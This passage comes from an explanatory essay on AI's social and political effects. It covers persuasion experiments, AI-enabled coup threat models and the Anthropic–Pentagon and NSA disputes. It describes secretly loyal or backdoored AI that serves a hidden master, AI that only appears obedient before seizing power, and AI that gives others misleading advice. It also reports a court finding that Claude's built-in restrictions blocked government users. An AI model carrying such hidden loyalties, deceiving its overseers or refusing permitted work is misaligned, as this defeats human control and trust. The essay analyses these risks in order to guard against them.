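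Voters have been even more hostile to data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures and approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Places that hold such votes may be unusually hostile to begin with, but in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, opposition extends well beyond those places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

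Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes one such case, a county in Arkansas that banned them until 2031 to protect its water supply. Both Republican and Democratic states have passed restrictions, but evidence that the issue decides elections is limited.

So far, opposition has done little to slow construction. *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes, 2026) puts spending on new American data centres at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $72.5 billion for all of 2025. *Giant data centers 1H26* (Uptime Institute, 2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites that would each use more than 100 megawatts. Opponents can delay a project or push it elsewhere, but developers have planned so many that total investment keeps growing.

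Most complaints about data centres concern electricity bills, water and noise, so opposition to them is a poor measure of how people feel about AI itself. Opponents mostly use petitions, council meetings and votes, unlike the people who have threatened or attacked AI staff. It is encouraging that local institutions have responded within months, but a town council can only decide what gets built on its land. Residents who worry about their jobs or their children's education have no comparable way to object, and blocking a data centre in Ohio will not stop an Ohio employer from using AI that runs in Texas.

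### Persuasion and shared information

Recent experiments are relevant to Karnofsky's fear that persuasive AI could leave societies unable to agree on facts. The largest so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect.

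The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People seem to respond to the number of factual claims and can't check them all during a conversation, so campaigns have a reason to use a model that makes some of them up.

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, where voters had probably heard less about the candidates, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

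These effects could decide a close election, but the experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while most voters ignore political messages. Rival campaigns would also use AI. AI can also improve people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

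Everyday use may be the greater danger. If millions of people ask the same few models about the news, whoever trains those models can influence all those people at once, without first having to win their attention. A slight slant would be hard to notice because each user sees only their own conversations.

### Is adoption slow enough for societies to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies will have more time than all this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption takes longest because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have good reason to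 adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve.

They also warn against confusing use with dependence. By 2024, about 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of the year, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still describes adoption as modest. Both descriptions can be true, since the survey left out small firms and counted firms that were only experimenting. The American payroll data also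 fit a slow change, with employment growing even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

But AI reached two-thirds of firms in a little over three years, much faster than electricity spread through factories. The firms in the French survey also expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment within three years. Employers can cut back on hiring long before they have reorganised their work, because they expect to need fewer people. Slow adoption may therefore protect people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one.

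Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest where a few organisations can cause a large change by themselves. AI developers do not have to wait for hospitals or ministries to adopt AI before using it to build better AI, as Anthropic already does. A campaign can flood a country with persuasive messages, and a criminal can exploit newly found weaknesses in cryptography, while the institutions they target are still deciding whether to buy the technology. In such cases, slow adoption by everyone else makes the problem worse because defenders are among the last to get the tools.

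## How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and fall if enough of them refuse to obey. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence limits even dictators, and that AI could end it by replacing these people. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of many human supporters.

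### How coups work without AI

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers use troops to take over the government, from executive coups, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one. More than 200 coups by force succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where executive coups are the greater danger. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but its checks and balances gradually broke down, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

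People who plan a military coup rarely have most of the army behind them, but a tenth of it can be enough, even if the rest would have preferred the old government. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot at each other, so most will side with whoever they think will win. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, each officer concludes that the others have accepted the new government and accepts it too. Some plotters have managed this in a single room, by telling the assembled commanders that everyone present had already agreed and waiting for objections.

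Established democracies are also protected because soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution. An officer who proposes a coup is therefore more likely to go to prison than to take power. Plotters who succeed still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread throughout society.

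AI could remove both obstacles. Robots could replace soldiers, who would otherwise have to be persuaded that the coup will succeed, and AI could keep the country running if officials and workers refuse to. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a challenge. A ruler with loyal AI would have less need of such people and less reason to fear them, and could even do without the allies who helped with the coup.

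The need for human cooperation has never been a very reliable check on power, since each of those 200 coups succeeded because enough people went along with it. AI that refused unlawful orders might restrain a ruler better than frightened conscripts do. The risk therefore depends largely on whose instructions the AI follows and who else has equally capable AI.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or small group. They do not expect this to happen by default, because people will press for government and military AI to obey the law. But even leaders with no thought of a coup have reasons to want obedient staff, and they often have the authority to insist. Singular loyalty could also arise from vague instructions. An army might train its systems to follow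 both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Its commanders may be reluctant to let a weapon decide whether an order is legal, since human operators make that judgement today.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would do its official job well until that person or group needed it. Once AI systems build their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Forethought reported in April 2025 that researchers had already built experimental models with hidden goals, but that detecting secret loyalties in far more capable systems might be very difficult. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's AI systems would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal and the rest were trained to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

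The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Few organisations can afford to build the best models, and a government might merge them into one project. If AI research is automated, the leading developer might also pull far ahead of the others. Its executives could keep the best model to themselves, citing security.

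Each of these risk factors makes the others more likely:

| What a leader already has | What it helps the leader to get | How |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers with singular loyalty | Secret loyalties in later systems | No human employee has to take part, so none can refuse or report it |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Singular loyalties in government and the army | The AI gives advice on how to win the political argument for obedient systems |
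| Exclusive access to the best AI | Secret loyalties | Outside auditors lack tools good enough to find them |
| Secret loyalties in widely used AI | Exclusive access | The AI works fully for its master and gives everyone else weaker help or misleading advice |

Forethought considers the link in the top row the most important, because a chief executive may find it easy to demand obedient AI inside a private company. In government, the same demand would at least attract attention from journalists and opposition politicians.

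### How many AI workers could one project run?

Large undertakings have always required many people who were willing to take part. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which employs about 1.5 million. Forethought estimates that by 2030, a single AI project could have the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

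- AI matches people at the relevant work while using as much computing power as a human brain, which Forethought puts at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- The project can afford to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at human speed. Both ends of this range imply a total of about 10²³ operations per second.
- Each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. This multiplies the number of workers by roughly five.

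The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because of uncertainty in the figure for the brain. Forethought estimates that the world has about 20 million researchers. The project would have about a quarter as many workers at the bottom of the range and 2,500 times as many at the top.

The estimate assumes that AI becomes as efficient as the brain, and its date holds only if that happens by 2030. A company would also need some of its computers to serve customers. But the estimate treats every copy as an average worker, although all of them could have the skills of an outstanding one. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do a month of eight-hour workdays in 24 hours.

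Even the lowest figure is nearly forty times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and none of these AI workers could resign. But most of them could only do computer work until robots improved. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but today's robots cannot do most of what a soldier or factory worker does.

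### From elected leader to dictator

A head of state could begin with measures that are legal and even popular. In one route, which combines several of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a president announces that AI agents will take over much of the government's work. The president requires the agents to put presidential instructions first and make only minimal checks on whether an action is legal. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the change, perhaps because the president is entitled to direct the executive branch.

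The president can now use legal powers that previous governments lacked the staff to exercise. Agencies investigate political opponents for minor offences that they overlook in allies, and few officials are left to object. The loss of these officials does the most damage in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

The army then buys autonomous weapons in a hurry because of tension with a rival power. The president argues that the weapons should obey the president, as commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this might be completely legal under current US law. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and Donald Trump met resistance from the military when he wanted its help to deter protests. Whether autonomous weapons refused illegal orders would depend on their instructions.

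Finally, the legislature tries to stop the president, who declares an emergency and sends the machines to shut the legislature down. Human officers object but no longer command enough of the army to prevent the shutdown. A general strike achieves little because AI does most of the work.

Until the final stage, other institutions could have intervened. The legislature could have refused to pay for the agents, the courts could have ruled against using them, and generals could have rejected weapons that put one person above the law. But each decision would have had a respectable justification, such as saving money or keeping up with an enemy, and nobody would have voted on the whole plan at once.

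This route doesn't require an intelligence explosion or secrecy. Hadshar pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could happen even if several equally capable companies were competing to supply the government. Most of its stages resemble what leaders have done in countries that have lost their democracies. With AI, though, the leader no longer has to keep thousands of supporters loyal.

### From company to state

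The leader of a company has no army and no authority over officials, so this route depends much more on technology. It begins when AI becomes better than people at AI research. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems. Some of the remaining engineers want these systems to refuse unethical instructions, but management says this would slow down the work. The systems end up obeying any instruction that is not clearly illegal, and the law may not forbid building a secret loyalty into a product.

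The chief executive then has the AI researchers make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Few human employees are left to notice. Since the company was the first to automate its research, its models are soon far ahead of everyone else's, and it becomes the main supplier to the government and the companies that design weapons. Government inspectors test the models, but the only AI capable of examining them thoroughly comes from the same company.

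After some years, AI systems that serve the executive are working inside every ministry and military command. A coup might follow if the government threatened to break up the company. Hadshar thinks the executive might never need a coup, because the systems could ignore certain orders and follow others while ministers still believed they were in charge.

For this to work, the company must gain and keep a large lead, its staff must fail to notice or report the plan, the government must depend on one supplier, and the hidden loyalty must survive every test and every new generation. Nobody has measured how likely these conditions are, but as an illustration, if each had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would be met about 6% of the time. With the same 50% chances, the true figure would be higher, because a large lead would make the other conditions easier to meet.

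The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives a 10% likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This is a personal judgement about unprecedented events, and other informed people could reasonably give a much lower or higher number. A coup by a head of state seems more likely than one by a company because it requires less from the technology and builds on powers the leader already has.

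### Power without a coup

Hadshar worries at least as much about slower changes that would leave the constitution in place. Power is still spread fairly widely. According to *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Far fewer organisations control the equipment for AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These shares show how few organisations would own most of the new AI workforce, though they do not give the companies political control.

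If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from AI companies instead of from workers' taxes. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of states funded by oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. Norway has oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But by Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If Norway has stayed democratic because most of its revenue comes from other sources, its example gives little reason to expect the same of a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

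Three kinds of oil state are too few to decide between these explanations. People also have political rights for reasons other than money. Pensioners and unemployed people can vote, and governments often take good care of pensioners. Hadshar accepts this and expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI. The worry is that people who live on state payments can no longer threaten to stop working, so they depend on the goodwill of whoever makes the payments. Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours that a country will no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to compete with others.

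An early lead in AI could also grow without anyone cheating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if growth rates keep rising, the leader pulls further ahead even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose the size of each country's economy is 1 divided by the number of years left until its growth would become infinite, and one country is a year ahead of another. When the leader has two years left, the follower has three, so the leader's economy is 1.5 times as large. It is three times as large when the leader has half a year left, and 11 times as large when the leader has a tenth of a year left. Under exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. No real economy can follow such a curve to the end, so the eventual gap depends on how soon growth slows down.

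People may fail to object to any of this because they do not understand what is happening. AI companies and governments have reasons to keep their most advanced work secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without excellent AI to follow. Many people will then rely on AI that may be biased towards the companies that built it, even if nobody intended this. In response to the objection that people would distrust what a chatbot tells them about its own developer, Hadshar argues that the public matters less here than groups such as journalists and judges, who will need AI to cope with the volume of information.

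A small group could seize power while elections continue. Hadshar imagines an America in which political parties use AI from large technology companies to help select candidates, so critics of those companies rarely get onto the ballot. The candidates compete over who will pay voters the most, and the voters, who are growing richer, are satisfied. Meanwhile, a small group decides on foreign policy and investment. Because no one has broken the law or cancelled a vote, it is hard to say when democracy ended or to rally people against the takeover.

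A regime of this kind might last longer than earlier ones. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a state with a large enough lead in AI would have no serious rivals. AI could also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. Hadshar is sceptical that anything will last forever, but thinks ten years of such rule would be bad enough.

### Would anyone stop it?

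Competition between companies is the best protection against a takeover by one of them. If several have models of similar quality, they can examine each other's systems, and a government can buy from more than one. But competition does little to restrain a president, who needs only enough of the companies to cooperate. The leaders of several companies might also share power, leaving everyone else no better off than if one leader held it alone.

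Armies usually take years to adopt new technology because they have long-standing suppliers and slow purchasing rules, and many officers distrust what they do not understand. Hadshar agrees, but finds this more worrying than reassuring. An army that has hardly used autonomous systems will have little practice in checking them, and a war scare could then make it buy thousands at once. The Manhattan Project took only a few years because its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Plotters also would not need an army made up entirely of machines, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. Slow adoption leaves more time to agree on whose orders the machines should follow, but it helps only if people use that time to do so.

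Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, so courts, voters and rival elites have reason to resist it. Hadshar doubts that this will be enough, because people often fail to act on shared interests. They may be preoccupied with unemployment or the danger of war, and the winners may have enough money to buy off those who could stop them. It may also be hard to tell an ordinary deal between business and government from one that will permanently remove everyone else's influence.

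The campaign against data centres shows that voters can organise against some of the richest companies in the world. But data centres are large buildings that people can see and hear, while few people would notice a change in the instructions of a government's AI agents.

Fear of misalignment might also deter plotters, since AI they cannot trust may turn on them. But someone might still attempt a coup with AI that only seemed obedient. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

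The most basic objection is that the argument concerns AI that does not yet exist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that they assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, power would probably become no more concentrated than it has been at other times in history. Anyone who expects progress to stall soon therefore has good reason to worry less about coups. The forecast that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 makes the assumption about expertise look less remote than it did in April 2025, but it does not cover robot soldiers.

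AI's hacking ability has advanced faster than the 2025 analysis allowed for. In 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others developed similar models. Anthropic argued that securing the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

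Anthropic's programme was a mild form of exclusive access, and it shows why the risk is hard to avoid. Releasing such a model to everyone would have helped criminals, and a small group of plotters could have used it too. Restricting it leaves a private company to decide whose computers get protected first. Forethought advises sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent and trusted parties, and the programme comes closer to that than to a chief executive's private use. But Anthropic chose the parties itself, and no law or public body had set the criteria.

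A coup by hacking is still out of reach even with Mythos, because it would also require armies to rely on large numbers of autonomous weapons. But Mythos suggests that the dangerous capabilities will arrive at different times, rather than all together as Forethought thought they might, and that some will arrive before governments have decided who should control them.

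## When does state interest in AI become dangerous?

A government that learns that a private company has a model as good at hacking as Mythos will want a say in what happens to that model. That is reasonable, since protecting people from attack is one of a government's main jobs. State interest becomes dangerous when officials can punish anyone who refuses them, and when no court, legislature or journalist can examine what they asked for.

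Armies want AI for planning, weapons and cyberattacks, and fear that an enemy will get it first. Intelligence agencies want to break codes and analyze more of what they collect. Both want secrecy, so that rivals cannot copy a method or fix a weakness. Many governments also want control at home. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covers only what the government buys, but a large enough customer can lead a company to change its product for everyone.

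Governments have several ways to put pressure on a developer:

| Means | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The state buys only from companies that accept its terms | The Pentagon's demand in 2026 for "any lawful use" of AI |
| Blacklisting | The state stops buying and makes its other suppliers stop too | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Compulsory orders | The law obliges a company to serve the state | The US Defense Production Act, under which the president can put government orders ahead of other customers |
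| Secrecy requests | An agency asks researchers to stop work or withhold results | The US National Security Agency's request about cryptography in 2026 |
| Travel limits | Officials or employers keep experts from going abroad | Chinese advice to AI executives in 2025 to avoid the United States |
| Ownership | The state buys shares or takes over the company | The US government's purchase of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |

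A company can turn down a contract, and it can challenge a compulsory order in court. An informal request is harder to contest because it may leave no public record and the officials who make it may have the power to blacklist the company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the government from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

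Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the terms. News reports at the time said Hegseth had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei objected that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

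Trump then used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* notes that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government punishing Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract.

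The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction that temporarily blocked both the designation under one of the laws and Trump's order. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

In August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government, and had no real grounds for thinking that it would sabotage its own model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin's evidence included the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

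The ruling did not cover the designation under the other law. In September, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for both the Pentagon and the defence industry (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one.

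Each side has therefore won a case. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) notes that Lin's decision stayed in effect after the appeals court ruled. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems, and the appeals court upheld one. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### Should a contractor limit lawful military use?

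The Pentagon holds that a contractor should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out, just as a company that sells trucks to an army does not choose where the army drives them. It also worries that an AI model, unlike a truck, could stop in the middle of an operation if its maker disapproves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the appeals court, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

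Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can change a private company's terms. The majority held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to stop thousands of other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. A contractor's software can, however, end up in military systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On this view, the law is aimed at hidden dangers, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract.

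Limiting AI to "lawful" uses also offers less protection than it seems to. US agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a detailed picture of millions of lives. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that policy. In both of the uses that Anthropic refused, AI could also replace people who might disobey a bad order.

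Still, a company's refusal offers weaker protection than a law. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and Anthropic could change its mind. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind every supplier and every administration, and nobody could accuse a private company of overruling an elected government.

The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin saw the Pentagon's action as punishment for criticism. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. The appeals court's reading gives the government wide discretion, since it can turn almost any disagreement with a supplier into a dispute about an essential term. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the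 Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Some of the damage goes beyond what the designation requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Doing so would deprive a contractor of a useful tool, but it would no longer have to prove that no employee had used Claude on a Pentagon project. Other developers can see that a refusal may lose them business, even when a judge has partly upheld it.

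### The request to pause cryptography research

The dispute with the Pentagon was largely public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, approached AI research on encryption much more quietly.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

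VandeHei was not sure that every company had agreed. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who say that all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had slowed almost to a stop in November.

The public learned of the problem in early December. On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and other authorities also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confused week in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

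On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks.

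The statement does not mention a pause, but it argues that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. For that point it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had responded to the week's events a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully. But Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a code when many experts have publicly tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

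The NSA reasonably answers that nobody can steal a discovery that nobody has made. Replacing the world's encryption will take years, and until then a stolen method could do great damage. How much a pause helps depends on how far behind competitors are. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, mentions an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic's pause had already lasted almost two months. If the same gap applies to cryptography, most of the American lead may be gone. The article also quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who thinks the NSA's approach will fail because foreign companies can do the same research without restrictions.

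The NSA is now considering going further, according to Reuters. Its proposals include security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and giving the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The proposals would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

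A first look would create a conflict of interest, because the NSA could use a weakness to spy before telling anyone to fix it. By most accounts, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Security clearances would also be a problem for the many foreign experts at American companies. One of the Reuters sources said that some might lose the right to see their own results.

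No published evidence shows that the companies agreed to pause out of fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions about encryption. But Anthropic reportedly stopped its work in October, just after losing in appeals court, and any company in that position would have reason to avoid another fight with the government.

### The Super Intelligence Force

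On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the other signatories as OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. One part of the government was thus partnering with a company that another part considered a security risk.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

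Little of what the force has done since then is public. Its clearest intervention came on 5 December, when Clayton issued a statement alongside the companies' own. Clayton called on developers to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House accord, and described cooperation with the government as essential to national security. The statement announced no new rules, but it made voluntary commitments sound more like obligations.

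The choice of an intelligence chief makes more sense given VandeHei's reporting on the NSA, which Clayton oversees. The agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of it, partly because no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the best models.

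Someone competent needs to test these models, and the tests may have to remain secret if they reveal how to carry out an attack. But a government can publish its rules without publishing its test results. After the Anthropic dispute, outsiders have some reason to question officials' motives, and as long as the criteria are secret, they cannot tell whether officials rejected a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed them.

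### Should the state own the most powerful AI?

If governments already test models in secret and ask companies to stop research, they could also take over the work openly. People use "nationalisation" for several arrangements. A state can buy shares and leave the managers alone, as the US government agreed to do when it took a stake in Intel without a board seat. It can run a public laboratory that competes with private ones. Or it can merge the leading developers into a single national project, perhaps with companies as contractors, much as the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for the Manhattan Project under the army's authority.

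Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation is the only way to control AI. Supporters of nationalisation mainly argue for accountability. If AI may decide wars and replace most workers, they say, a few executives should not control it simply because their companies built it first. They also argue that a single national project would end the race between American companies and the corner-cutting that comes with it. The project could guard model weights as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs, and the public would own the profits. It would also be much harder for a chief executive to use secretly loyal AI to take over the state.

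Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has long opposed this kind of control. In 2023 he warned in his writing on AI and existential risk that sweeping government power over computing could itself become a grave threat to freedom. Competition also gives customers and citizens alternatives. A public monopoly might be slow and wasteful, and Congress could find it hard to break up an agency that the army and the intelligence services had come to depend on.

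A single national project would make a coup harder for a company executive but easier for a president, who would have to capture only one organisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging the Western projects, largely because this would concentrate power. Merging them might also make China race harder, and it is unclear whether one project would be more secure, since it could spend more on protection but would be a more tempting target.

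A merger would remove the means of resistance that Anthropic had in its dispute. Anthropic could refuse two uses of its model because it owned the model, and it had lawyers, other customers and two courts to turn to. An official in a national project with the same objections could complain to a superior, resign or leak. However, Congress might write better limits for a public project than any company would write for itself. A national project with strong safeguards could therefore be safer than private companies under secret pressure, but until those safeguards are law, the government would be asking people to trust it with far more power than it has now.

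Public shares and public laboratories carry much less of this risk because they leave rivals in place. They can also achieve some of the same aims, such as giving taxpayers part of the profits and the government its own experts. The strongest argument for a single project is security during an intelligence explosion, when the theft of a model could be disastrous, but that is also when the people in charge of the project would be hardest to remove.

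### How states endanger their own experts

States also put direct pressure on the people who do the work. Nikolai Vavilov was one of the leading plant scientists of the twentieth century. In Leningrad in the 1920s and 1930s, he built one of the world's largest seed collections so that Soviet breeders could develop hardier crops. The state paid for this work because it needed food, and it expected quick results.

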